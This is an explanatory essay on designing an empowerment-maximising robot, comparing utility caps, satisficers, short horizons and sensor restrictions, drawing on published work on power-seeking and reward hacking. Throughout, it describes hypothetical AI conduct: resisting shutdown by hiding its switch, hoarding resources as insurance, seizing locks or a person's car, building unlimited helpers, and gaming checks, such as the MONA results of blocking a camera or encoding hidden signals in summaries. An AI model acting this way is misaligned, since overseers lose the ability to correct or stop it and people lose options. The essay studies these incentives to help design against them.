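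Raising the cap to 6 bits would reward the robot for two more items, but it would also raise the person's possible loss to 0.6 bits, or about a third of 32 outcomes. The robot also might not choose the battery and the lifting tool, because two desk lamps that it can switch on and off add as many bits and may be easier to reach.

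## What a capped robot still has reason to do

With a hard cap of 4 bits, Dock and Stockpile tied at 5.4. The tie depends on the assumption that a robot on its dock keeps its 4 bits all night. But a fuse can blow, a cleaner can unplug the cable or a wheel can jam, leaving the robot with no options. Once the robot allows for such failures, Stockpile scores higher than Dock.

### The certainty argument

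A cap changes how the robot's score is calculated, but the robot still searches for the plan with the highest expected score. It cannot be certain of staying at the cap, and spare resources can make that more likely. It therefore has a reason to gather them as insurance, even though they add nothing to its score when all goes well.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a robot on its dock has a 95% chance of keeping its 4 bits until morning and otherwise ends up with none. With eight spare parts and batteries, the chance of having at least 4 bits rises to 99.9%. At w = 0.1 and c = 4, the expected scores are:

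Dock: 5 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 4 = 5.38

Stockpile: 5 + 0.1 × 0.999 × 4 = 5.3996

With the cap, Stockpile still wins by about 0.02. Its lead was 0.8 without the cap, so the cap cuts the incentive to stockpile to about a fortieth of what it was but does not remove it.

In general, suppose that extra resources raise the robot's chance of holding the capped level by Δp and cost the person h bits. Hoarding pays when

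w·c·Δp > h.

Since Δp cannot exceed 1, the gain stays within the w·c guarantee, and the robot still leaves the locks alone. But it can still have reason to cause smaller losses. To gain 0.0196, it would take away up to 13 of a person's 1,024 outcomes. A person with 32 outcomes is safe at these numbers, because losing even one reduces their empowerment by 0.046 bits.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that extra resources help. A desk lamp doesn't help a robot whose fuse has blown, and a robot that climbs down to the basement for batteries may fall on the stairs. If the trip lowered its chance of keeping 4 bits to 94%, the robot would stay on the dock. The cap therefore gives the robot a reason to fetch only what protects it, whereas an uncapped robot values a lamp as much as a battery.

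Additional insurance also loses value faster than additional independent options do. If each battery cuts the remaining risk to a tenth, the first adds 0.018 to the score, the second 0.0018 and the third 0.00018. A penalty of 0.001 per trip would stop the robot after two batteries. An uncapped robot gains 0.1 from every part, so the same penalty would never stop it. A robot that plans over many nights at γ = 0.99 would fetch four batteries, because the penalty applies only once per trip but each battery protects the robot every night.

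Under lexical priority there is no such stopping point. When the human term ties, any Δp above zero determines the robot's choice, and there is nearly always some further risk to reduce. *Mild optimization*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the extreme example of an AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes it very slightly more probable that at least one is pink, that plan has the highest expected utility.

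The person can also be a risk to the robot's empowerment. If part of the 5% risk comes from nights when the person switches the robot off, hiding the switch protects the 4 bits as well as a battery does. As with an order to switch off, the human term prevents the robot from hiding the switch only if its estimate of E_H includes the person's ability to stop it.

### Satisficers and their helpers

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 5.3, it would accept either Dock, at 5.38, or Stockpile, at 5.3996. The capped robot has to choose Stockpile because its expected value is higher, however small the difference, so the certainty argument applies to the capped robot but not to the satisficer.

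Both designs have a level above which more empowerment stops mattering, but they apply the cap at different points. The capped robot calculates min(E_R, c) for each possible result and then averages. If it averaged first and then capped, a cap of 3.5 bits would remove the 0.02, since Dock averages 3.8 bits and Stockpile about 12. But a plan with a one-in-six chance of 24 bits that otherwise wrecks the robot averages 4 bits, so it would score the same as a night on the dock.

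A satisficer can meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, a weakness Armstrong (2011) described in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong's example is an AI with a target of nine expected paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having built ten. A paperclip maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it produces at least as many expected paperclips as a satisficer would. If the satisficer has some plan that reaches its target, it can therefore also reach the target by becoming a maximiser and leaving the planning to its new self. For an AI that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than working out the plan. Armstrong concludes that, unless designers find a very good way to forbid this change, people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

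Several readers objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to become a maximiser. That is correct, and it makes the title too strong. The argument shows only that the satisficer has no reason to avoid the change either. Another reader, BruceyB, described a case where it does have a reason to change. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse and get ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects 8.5 on average and misses her target. A maximiser would hold out for ten and average exactly nine, so Sally rewrites herself as one. Other readers replied that a satisficer that chose its whole strategy in advance could commit to refusing the nine.

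Another comment describes a more practical danger. An easy way to reach a modest target is often to build a helper that gathers resources without limit and may carry on after its maker has stopped. In the building, the robot might program a cleaning machine to bring it batteries. The cap applies only to the robot's own term, so nothing limits how many the machine collects. A satisficer might or might not build such a helper, but the capped robot has a positive reason to, because a steady supply of batteries raises its chance of staying at the cap. The human term restrains the robot only if it forecasts how the machine will eventually affect the person's options.

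### Retargetability

Armstrong's argument concerns AIs that can change themselves or build others. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reach a related conclusion about satisficers that do neither. Their example is the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit does in four, so a maximiser stays alive under most assignments.

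Turner and other colleagues had earlier proved results of this kind for agents that act optimally, and Turner and Tadepalli show that optimality isn't needed. Their result relies instead on retargetability, which here means that whenever the agent's settings lead it to choose death, swapping the utilities of death and a fruit leads it to choose the fruit. If there are n suitable swaps that never produce the same settings twice, at least n times as many settings favour the larger group of outcomes as favour the smaller one.

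A satisficer that picks at random among all outcomes above its threshold is retargetable, because its choice depends only on each outcome's utility. With a threshold of 5, it picks death a third of the time, averaged over the six assignments, as often as a maximiser does. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. A rule that always takes the same action, whatever the utilities, is not retargetable.

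In the building example, the robot can bring up any combination of the eight spare parts, including none, so it has 2^8 = 256 plans. If all of them clear the threshold and leave the person no worse off, a satisficer that picks at random stays on its dock one night in 256 on average. Nearly all its acceptable plans involve some hoarding, even though it gains nothing by hoarding.

### What such theorems leave out

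In two papers, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad criticises the use of these theorems to argue that advanced AIs with many different goals would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that it is easy to confuse the claims that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. For example, money would help most people reach their goals, but few rob banks to get it, because they also care about other things.

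The capped robot supports this distinction, since it still hoards batteries but does not pursue the locks to take over the building. Thorstad's 2024 paper lists bounded utility among several simple fixes that defenders of the argument would have to rule out.

Another objection concerns swapping utilities. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that tells us almost nothing about how the first person will behave, or how easily that person could have turned out differently. The objection is strong when a designer writes the objective by hand, as with E_R, since nobody draws it at random from a set of permutations. It has less force when a robot learns its objective, because training may produce the wrong one, though even then the theorems don't give the probability of that happening.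 The objection doesn't apply to the certainty argument, which derives a robot's behavior from a known objective.

Thorstad also proposes a thought experiment called Dreamland. The theorems favour avoiding shutdown partly because they represent it as a single state with no exits. Suppose designers replace that state with a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in forever but never leave. The same theorems then favour entering the network. Either designers can remove the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland, or a sophisticated AI would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case counting states is a poor guide to the AI's behaviour.

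A robot with a self-empowerment term cannot give the sophisticated answer, because the term counts distinguishable outcomes. Twenty coloured lamps on the dock would give it 20 more bits of empowerment. A capped robot would then be far above its cap while the dock had power, but a blown fuse would turn off the lamps along with everything else.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to part of Thorstad's earlier paper. It defines an agent's power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Suppose one position offers everything another does and a little more in every direction. Then any agent that maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will prefer the stronger position, and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Utilities in this model already lie between 0 and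 1, so a cap on utility does not prevent this result. The result would not hold if the agent could already guarantee some outcome from the weaker position, as the robot could if its dock never failed.

Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents with unknown goals will choose. For example, suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes. In one position it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another it can raise the probability of any one to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless chooses the first position, because a perfect outcome is certain there and has a probability of only 11/12 in the second. An agent that values only one outcome chooses the second, where it can get that outcome with probability 1/4 instead of 1/9.

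A cap makes the robot much more like the agent that is easy to please. All levels of empowerment from 4 bits up are equally good to it, and only a few failures are bad, so it has most to gain from the power to prevent losses. A designer should therefore check a capped robot more for signs of defence than for signs of expansion. Signs of defence include unrequested backup batteries, a locked cupboard or a second charging point.

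### Removing the last 0.02

The simplest fix is to have the robot stay put by default whenever plans tie. A satisficer with this default stays on its dock as long as the dock meets its threshold. The default doesn't affect the capped robot, because its plans' values, 5.38 and 5.3996, don't tie. The designer would have to add a margin, so that the robot acts for its own sake only if it gains more than, say, 0.05. The robot would then ignore the 0.02 difference, but it would also recharge later. Away from the dock, it would not turn back until that reduced its risk of losing the capped level by more than 12.5 percentage points. The margin must apply only to the robot's own term, or the robot would also ignore chances to give the person up to 0.05 bits. Staying put is also a poor default for a robot that is holding a ladder.

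A small penalty on change works better. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), introduces attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. It produced cautious behaviour in small grid worlds and in environments based on Conway's Game of Life. A rough equivalent in the building subtracts 0.01 from a plan's score for each bit by which the plan changes the robot's uncapped E_R. Stockpile adds eight bits, so its score drops to about 5.32, below Dock's. A robot that goes from 2 bits to 4 by recharging gains 0.2 and loses 0.02, so it still recharges. If the designer applies the penalty only once but the protection lasts for many nights, the penalty has to be much larger. The robot also loses its reason to keep the spare battery that would have helped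 when the pipe burst.

A designer could instead put a threshold on the probability itself and give no credit for security beyond 95%. The robot's term becomes w·c·min(p, 0.95), where p is its chance of holding the capped level. Dock and Stockpile then tie at 5.38, which removes the 0.02 difference. The tie still permits hoarding because, as Arbital observes of a similar rule, a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also clears a threshold of 0.95. But a default of inaction or a tiny penalty for effort is now enough to break the tie and keep the robot on its dock.

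This combination probably has the smallest drawback of the repairs, which is that the robot tolerates a 5% risk of failure every night. If the nights are independent, it has only about a 21% chance of getting through a month without a failure. A rule that the robot must never let its estimated chance of success fall below 95% might lead it to cover its battery gauge. Armstrong warned in the comments that an AI with a similar rule would blind itself or turn itself off, since it would then never receive bad news.

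The last repair is to stop maximising altogether. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that aim for a target range. The user chooses which quantities to track and the region where their expected totals should fall. One example in the paper is buying ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

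At each step the agent selects several candidate actions, works out a target region it could still reach after each one, and randomises among the actions so that the average of these targets stays within the current region. After seeing the result of its action, it moves the target to fit the new situation and shrinks it if necessary. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the original region if that region is reachable, the agent's model is correct, and the model has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. Many policies usually qualify, so the designer can favour the more cautious ones.

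For the robot, the region might require an average of between 3 and 5 bits of E_R. Dock qualifies with an average of 3.8 bits, but Stockpile averages about 12 and is excluded. No other repair forbids the stockpile outright. The range must apply to the uncapped value of E_R, because with the cap in place Stockpile averages 3.996 bits and would qualify.

However, a plan with a one-in-three chance of 12 bits and a two-in-three chance of a dead robot also averages 4 bits, so the designer needs the additional safety criteria to exclude it. A range also has an upper limit, which gives the robot a reason to get rid of useful things. For example, it may have to carry away a toolbox that someone leaves on its dock. And if the designer sets a range for the person as well, a robot that has secured the person's 5 bits has no reason to provide a sixth.

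## Measuring the robot's options over a short horizon

A cap or a target range requires the designer to decide how many options are enough. The designer can avoid choosing that number by counting only what the robot could do in its next few steps, because the number of steps already limits the score. For a robot with |A| actions, the ceiling set by the number of action sequences, which was far too high to matter in the block world, falls in step with n:

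E_R ≤ n·log2|A|.

Suppose a robot on an open grid can step in four directions or stay put. Over three steps it has 125 possible action sequences, so its empowerment can be at most 6.97 bits. Many sequences end in the same cell, so the robot can reach only 25 cells, and its empowerment is 4.64 bits. Over 20 steps it can reach 841 cells, which gives 9.72 bits, against a maximum of 46.4 bits.

The guarantee for a hard cap also holds with this ceiling in place of c. With w = 0.1 and three steps, a single choice by this robot can reduce the person's empowerment by at most about 0.7 bits. But a hard-capped term stops growing once the robot's empowerment reaches c, while this robot reaches its ceiling only if all 125 sequences lead to different results, so it can nearly always gain a little more, as it can under smooth saturation.

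### Twenty locks in three steps

A short horizon also changes how much each extra option is worth. Suppose the robot is on its dock with open floor around it and gains remote control of the building's locks, each of which takes one step to change. In three steps it can change at most three locks, however many it controls. With twenty locks, it can reach 2,375 combinations of lock settings and position, or 11.2 bits. The first lock adds 0.60 bits, the twentieth adds 0.18, and a hundredth would add 0.04. Without the limit on steps, every lock would add a full bit.

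At a weight of 0.1, takeover therefore scores lower (4 + 1.12 = 5.12) than staying on the dock (5 + 0.46 = 5.46). The short horizon helps less under lexical priority, because even a tiny gain in empowerment decides a tie. The robot would still collect unused parts if it could use them within three steps.

The result also depends on what the designer counts as one action. If a single network message can set all twenty locks at once, the robot has more than a million possible messages. Its three-step score rises to 23.7 bits, and Takeover wins again with 6.37. A short horizon therefore limits a robot that has to turn keys one at a time much more than one with access to the building's control system.

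### What agents do at different horizons

In their 2013 introduction to empowerment, Salge and colleagues compare several horizons in a maze of 10 × 10 cells. Over one step, only the walls next to the agent matter, so an agent locked in a small room can score as high as one in an open field. Over five steps, scores range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits (about 11 to 46 reachable cells), and the best-connected cells score highest. Over 100 steps, the agent can reach every cell from every other, so all cells score the same and the agent has no reason to prefer any.

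A very long horizon could therefore also remove the incentive to gather options, but only if the agent's sensors register few enough outcomes for it to reach them all. A hundred cells would meet this condition, but a building with dozens of independent switches has far too many combinations.

Jung, Polani and Stone, in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012), informally looked for the shortest horizon that produced the desired behaviour in each of several simulated control problems, such as balancing a pendulum. They did not consider safety. Their agents greedily maximised empowerment, and short horizons were enough. To cover more time without increasing the number of action sequences, the agents held each action constant for several simulation steps. The same method would let the grid robot look 21 steps ahead with three actions, each held for seven steps, while its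 empowerment ceiling stayed at 6.97 bits.

*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes agents that first trained on empowerment alone, at various horizons, and then learned to reach each possible goal in their environment. Empowerment training made the later learning faster, but the benefit shrank when the horizon was too short or too long. The best length depended on the environment. The proposed remedy is a discounted mixture of short-term and long-term empowerment. The discount factor, λ, made little difference to performance, so the experimenters fixed it at 0.95. The mixture is convenient for training, but it puts distant options back into the score, and a designer worried about hoarding would want to exclude them.

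An agent can also look less far ahead than its stated number of steps suggests. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava, with a narrow bridge to a much larger area. A ten-step horizon was long enough to cover the crossing. But there were about 62 billion ten-step sequences, too many to check, and only those that began with four specific steps crossed the bridge. An agent that sampled sequences at random started towards the bridge in 2% of 100 runs, compared with 52% for the best of the improved search methods. A robot that has been harmless because its search misses most opportunities could therefore start gathering options after a software update improves the search, even if n stays the same.

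### Planning further than the measure reaches

The measurement horizon determines which options count in a given situation, while the planning horizon determines how many future situations the robot considers when it acts. Salge and Polani describe a greedy method, which takes the best next situation, and an agent that finds the best situation anywhere and plans a route to it. They note that the second approach is infeasible in general, but it may be feasible in a small building.

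A greedy robot with a three-step measure has no reason to visit a basement ten steps away, because no single next step would change its score. It would still take a tool lying beside it. Acquiring one thing can also bring another within range, as when the block-world agents picked up a block because it let them cross a stream of lava. The fewer steps the measure covers, the closer together such opportunities have to be for the robot to move from one to the next.

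The same applies to switching off. A greedy robot would not hide its switch in the afternoon to prevent a shutdown that evening. But if a person is already reaching for the switch, the robot's empowerment is about to fall from 4.64 bits to zero. A shorter horizon does not eliminate the incentive to prevent that, and only the human term can outweigh it.

Now let the robot plan far ahead, adding up its three-step empowerment at every future step with a discount factor γ. Suppose a trip to the basement takes 20 steps and costs one bit at each of them, because the stairs are narrow. Afterwards, the parts the robot carries add one bit at every step. The trip pays when

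γ^20 / (1 − γ) > (1 − γ^20) / (1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ^20 > 1/2, or γ above about 0.966. At γ = 0.99 the robot gives up 18.2 bit-steps and gains 81.8, so it stockpiles. At γ = 0.9 it would give up 8.8 to gain 1.2, so it stays where it is. It measures only three steps of options in both cases.

A designer who wants a short horizon to prevent hoarding therefore has to limit planning as well as measurement, but must not apply the same limit to the person's options. Salge and Polani call the time horizon a critical limitation of their method and its central free parameter. They write that a robot protecting human empowerment might stop a bullet or prevent a fall into a pit, but would need a vastly longer horizon to accept environmental laws, which restrict what people can do today to prevent lasting damage. The formula allows a different n for each term, so a designer could measure E_R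 over three steps and E_H over as many as the robot can compute.

### Discount factors and power-seeking

The idea that short-sighted agents seek less power has some mathematical support. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and its results depend on the discount factor γ, which sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards.

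One of their examples has a starting point with three exits. One leads to a permanent shutdown state and the others to two rooms, which the agent cannot leave. Each room has two further positions. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either, but in the left-hand room it can stay in only one and must keep returning from the other. If every position's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the right-hand room 2/3, whatever the discount factor. The left-hand room has

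(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ),

which equals 2/3 at γ = 0 and falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1. The right-hand room's advantage exists only for an agent that cares about later steps.

The agent's behaviour also changes with γ. At γ = 0 it compares only the rewards one step away, and each of the three exits is equally likely to have the highest, so it chooses shutdown for a third of randomly drawn goals. At γ = 1 it looks for the best place to stay permanently. Shutdown is one of four such places, so it chooses shutdown for a quarter of goals. The difference is small because the environment is small. Turner and Tadepalli prove that in this example, for any reward function, at least three-quarters of the ways of rearranging its rewards favour avoiding shutdown at γ = 1. The earlier proof gave at least half. In Pac-Man, which has far more places to end up, they suggest that perhaps only one reward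 function in a million favours dying at once.

Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold at every discount factor γ, but they require one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other. The results that cover more ordinary environments are for γ = 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, which is their closest claim to hoarding.

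Thorstad objects that the theorems give little support to this conjecture, because an agent can tend to keep options open without tending to gather as many as possible. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even close off an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

Neither the reassurance at γ = 0 nor Thorstad's objection helps much with a self-empowerment term. The theorems concern agents whose goals could be anything, so a short-sighted agent has no particular reason to prefer the room with more options, but E_R directly rewards having more options. A robot with γ = 0 still goes wherever its next score is highest, and that score already includes n steps of possible futures. E_R also rises with every additional outcome, so the formula includes the step from keeping options to gathering them, which Thorstad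 finds unproved.

### Twenty steps from the charger

A short-horizon measure is least useful for the slowly draining battery. Suppose the robot uses one unit of charge per step, whether it moves or not, and its charger is 20 steps away, so it must turn back while it still has 20 units. Its three-step score depends on the remaining charge as follows.

| Units left | Cells within three steps | E_R (bits) |
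|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 25 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A greedy robot compares its possible next situations, so its calculation first reflects the coming loss when it has three units left, 17 too few to reach the charger. The lower score does not help it choose a direction, because every action uses a unit and leads to the same score. The robot stops 20 steps from the charger, or wherever its last few moves have taken it.

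Extending the measure to 20 steps barely solves the problem. If the robot has 20 units left, a step towards the charger lets it arrive with its last unit, recharge and move once more. This adds at most three cells to the 761 it could otherwise reach, a gain of about 0.006 bits. Sampling error would easily hide this gain, and one more wasted step would leave the robot stranded. To respond with 40 units left, the robot needs a horizon of about 40 steps, which raises the measure's ceiling from 7 bits to 93.

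Long-range planning is a better solution. At γ = 0.99, a robot with a three-step measure loses 464 bit-steps if it is stranded for good, so a trip that gets it to the charger in time is well worth making. But the basement trip was also worthwhile at γ = 0.99, so the planning that keeps the robot from being stranded also gives it a reason to stockpile.

### Making a low charge count sooner

The rule that made injuries count for the dungeon companion, with actions failing more often as health falls, is called health-performance consistency. A designer could apply the same repair to a robot's battery. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, give the formula. Let f = h/h_max be the character's remaining health as a share of its maximum, and let p(r′|a,r) be the normal probability that action a leads from situation r to situation r′. The adjusted probabilities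 are

f·p(r′|a,r) for any new situation r′, and

1 − f + f·p(r|a,r) for staying in the present one.

At half health, an action that normally always works has a 50% chance of doing nothing. The 2018 game used the formula for computer-controlled enemies, which tried to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. The enemies looked three steps ahead and began with two health points, so one hit halved the success rate of their actions. Guckelsberger and colleagues describe the adjustment as an optimisation and say a long enough horizon would make it unnecessary.

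If f is the robot's battery charge, the grid robot's one-step empowerment falls from 2.32 bits at full charge to 1.92 at 90%, 1.53 at 75%, 1.00 at 50% and 0.50 at 25%. The score now falls from the first unit of charge used. A real robot at half charge moves as reliably as it does at full charge, so the designer would apply the adjustment only when calculating E_R. Using it to predict where the robot will go would produce bad plans.

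Even so, the greedy robot 20 steps from its charger can run out of charge. Its score falls by the same amount whichever way it moves, until the charger comes within range of the measure. If standing still uses less charge than moving, standing still scores best, and the robot waits in place until its battery is empty. The repair works in a fight because the character can choose between being hit and stepping aside, which changes its health on the next turn. The robot has no such choice when its battery is draining slowly and the charger is out of range. It needs to plan as far as the charger, or the designer needs to give it a separate rule, such as a minimum charge at which it returns to the charger.

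If the robot plans far ahead, the adjustment helps by making it recharge early instead of at the last possible moment, but it also restores part of the incentive to accumulate. The share f cannot exceed 1, so a cupboard full of batteries adds nothing while the robot is fully charged. But those batteries would keep f close to 1 on later days. This matters because the score falls fastest near full charge, and losing the first tenth of the charge lowers it by 0.40 bits. A robot that plans ahead would therefore gain from a charging point in every room.

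Doubling the battery's capacity would also help, by halving the share of charge that each step uses. If the robot could edit the recorded maximum, it could raise f without charging by lowering that maximum. Guckelsberger and colleagues mention that designers can replace the straight-line relation with a curve. A curve that stayed flat down to, say, 60% charge would remove the robot's reason to keep topping up, but the warning would come later.

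### Training that rewards one step at a time

The best experimental evidence on short planning horizons comes from training AI systems on other tasks. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent as if γ were zero, so that later rewards never reinforce an earlier action. An overseer provides the foresight by rewarding each action for how useful it looks for the future.

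They prove that such an agent, when choosing an action, has an incentive to control the present reward and approval but not later situations or rewards, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way has an incentive to control all of them. The first agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

Camera Dropbox, the experiment closest to a robot in a building, is a small grid world with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and the episode ends when the camera records a box going in. With a long planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with a box and then put both boxes in the hole. With a one-step horizon and good approval, it delivered one box and stopped. When the experimenters added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer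 horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

The other two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write correct but trivial tests. The model earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With the one-step method, it earned lower rewards and wrote better code.

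In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained one step at a time did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

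These results support limiting how far ahead a robot plans, particularly where it could tamper with a camera or a switch now to benefit later. They give less support to measuring E_R over a short horizon. In all three tasks, the cheating needed at least two steps, and the first brought a benefit only later. Picking up a nearby tool raises E_R immediately, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not prevent cheating that brings a benefit in one step.

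The source of the foresight also matters. In another test on loan applications, the experimenters replaced the overseer's judgement with a forecast. They let a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used its result as the approval, and the hidden signals came back. E_R is more like that forecast than an overseer's judgement, because the robot computes it by simulating what its actions would lead to, and no person judges whether the extra options are worth having.

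Farquhar and colleagues also warn that their method only removes an incentive from training, and a trained model may still pursue long plans for other reasons. A robot that calculates its score before every move and takes the best next step has less opportunity to do this, so the proof about incentives may apply to it better than the experiments do. None of the experiments included an empowerment term or a person whose options the agent was meant to protect.

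A robot could use the method more directly by relying on its owner's foresight instead of E_R. The owner would approve returning to the charger at a third of full charge, or keeping one lifting tool for emergencies, but not a trip for eight unused parts. However, the robot would then recharge in time only if the owner had thought about the battery, and E_R was supposed to make that kind of foresight unnecessary.

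## Counting only the robot's physical integrity

With a horizon of only three steps, a robot still raises its empowerment score by picking up the tool beside it, because every outcome it can reach in those steps counts. A designer can instead limit the kinds of outcome that count. If only the positions of the robot's own joints count, a tool, a bank balance or a network login adds nothing to its score, however long the horizon.

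### Choosing which outcomes count

Empowerment measures how much a set of actuators can affect a set of sensors, and the designer can leave items out of either set. Salge and Polani call this partial-sensor empowerment. Leaving sensors out makes the calculation much faster, but it also determines which differences between situations have any value. With position sensors alone, the term rewards only mobility, but with a camera it may also reward standing where the robot can reach many different views.

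Salge and colleagues describe an early experiment in which an agent moves around a grid with a box in the middle, and each cell is scored by the agent's empowerment over five steps. When the agent can push the box and sense where it is, the cells near the box score highest. When it can push the box but not sense it, all cells score the same, as if there were no box. When the box is immovable, the cells beside it score lower because the box is in the way, whether or not the agent senses it.

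A measure that counts only joint positions would treat the robot's surroundings in the same way. A tool is like the box that the agent can push but not sense. The measure wouldn't count what the robot does with the tool, so the robot would have no reason to collect tools. A heavy wardrobe against the robot's shoulder is like the immovable box. It blocks some of the arm's positions, so the robot would have a reason to get clear of it.

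The robot can still use sensors excluded from the empowerment calculation to predict the results of its actions, as the block-world agents of Salge and colleagues did. For example, it could use its camera to spot a staircase and predict a fall, while counting only the joint positions it could reach afterwards.

Restricting only the actuators achieves much less. A robot whose only counted actuators are its motors can still press light switches with its hand, and if its camera is a counted sensor, every switch adds to the score.

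### Three joints and 64 poses

The counted sensors set a ceiling on the term. If they can distinguish |S| different readings, then

E_R = max [H(S) − H(S|A)] ≤ log2|S|,

because H(S|A) cannot be negative and the uncertainty about |S| readings cannot exceed log2|S|.

Suppose the robot has three joints with four positions each, and its score counts only the joint sensors. It has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible poses, so its score cannot exceed 6 bits. If all three joints can move at once, one position per step, the robot can get from any pose to any other in three steps. A healthy robot with room to move therefore scores exactly 6 bits. One jammed joint leaves 16 poses, or 4 bits, and a second leaves 4 poses, or 2 bits.

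In the building at night, Dock and Stockpile now both score 5 + 0.6 = 5.6, while Takeover scores 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. Under lexical priority, Dock and Stockpile tie on both terms, so the objective gives the robot no reason to go to the basement. Like a hard cap, the ceiling also limits the person's loss in a single choice to at most 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 bits.

With the short horizon, planning far enough ahead to get the robot back to its charger also made a trip to the basement worthwhile. Counting only the robot's poses avoids this problem. At γ = 0.99, the robot loses 600 bit-steps if its battery runs out for good, so it has a strong reason to recharge. The unused parts in the basement add no poses, so planning further ahead does not make them worth fetching, except as insurance.

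The robot needs to plan, because extending the measure's horizon gives no earlier warning that charge is running out. Suppose each step uses one unit of charge. Three units are enough to reach all 64 poses, so the score is 6 bits whether three units or three hundred remain.

The ceiling rises with the resolution of the joint sensors. If each sensor distinguishes 1,024 positions, three joints give 30 bits, and at a weight of 0.1 the person's possible loss rises to 3 bits out of 5. The robot loses 10 bits if one joint jams, so it would let the person lose almost 1 bit to prevent the jam. The designer can avoid this by counting four broad positions per joint and using the finer readings only to control the arm.

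The measurement horizon also has to be long enough for the robot to reach every pose. Over a single step, the robot can reach 8 poses (3 bits) if all three joints are at the end of their range, but 27 poses (4.75 bits) if all three are in a middle position, so the term would reward the robot for keeping its joints in middle positions.

Salge and colleagues consider a measure useless for guiding behaviour if it gives every situation the same score. They call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the all-powerful gods who had to act through limited human fighters in the Trojan War. But if a robot should stop gathering options, its designer wants equal scores, as long as the score drops when something breaks.

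### How rooms and vehicles become valuable again

A designer who wants the robot to avoid getting stuck in a cupboard might reasonably add a position sensor. The term then counts combinations of pose and place. If the robot can take any pose in any place it reaches, its score changes as follows.

| Places within reach | Combinations | E_R (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One locked room | 64 | 6 |
| Four rooms with open doors | 256 | 8 |
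| Sixteen rooms, using the building's keys | 1,024 | 10 |
| 4,096 places, using a car | 262,144 | 18 |

Keys and cars are valuable to the robot again, even though it counts only its own body and its location. With four rooms open to it, the robot gains 10 bits of empowerment by taking the person's car. At a weight of 0.1 on its own empowerment, it takes the car if the person loses less than one bit. The block-world agents counted only their position, and they still dug tunnels, built staircases and bridged a stream of lava.

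If the term covered whatever was attached to the robot, the robot could also raise its score by attaching more parts. A fourth joint with four positions would add 2 bits, as much as repairing a jammed one. The designer therefore has to name the three joints that count.

The robot should not be able to edit this list of counted sensors either. Klyubin and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, to arrange an agent's sensors for the highest four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each sensor. The search produced different layouts for different starting places. A robot that could choose its own counted sensors would have a reason to run a similar search, and adding a position sensor would easily raise its empowerment.

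### Able to move, undamaged and switched on

"Physical integrity" could mean that the robot can move its body, that its body is undamaged, or that it is still running. The number of available poses measures the first but only sometimes reflects the other two.

| Condition | E_R (bits) | Damaged? | Running? |
|---|---|---|---|
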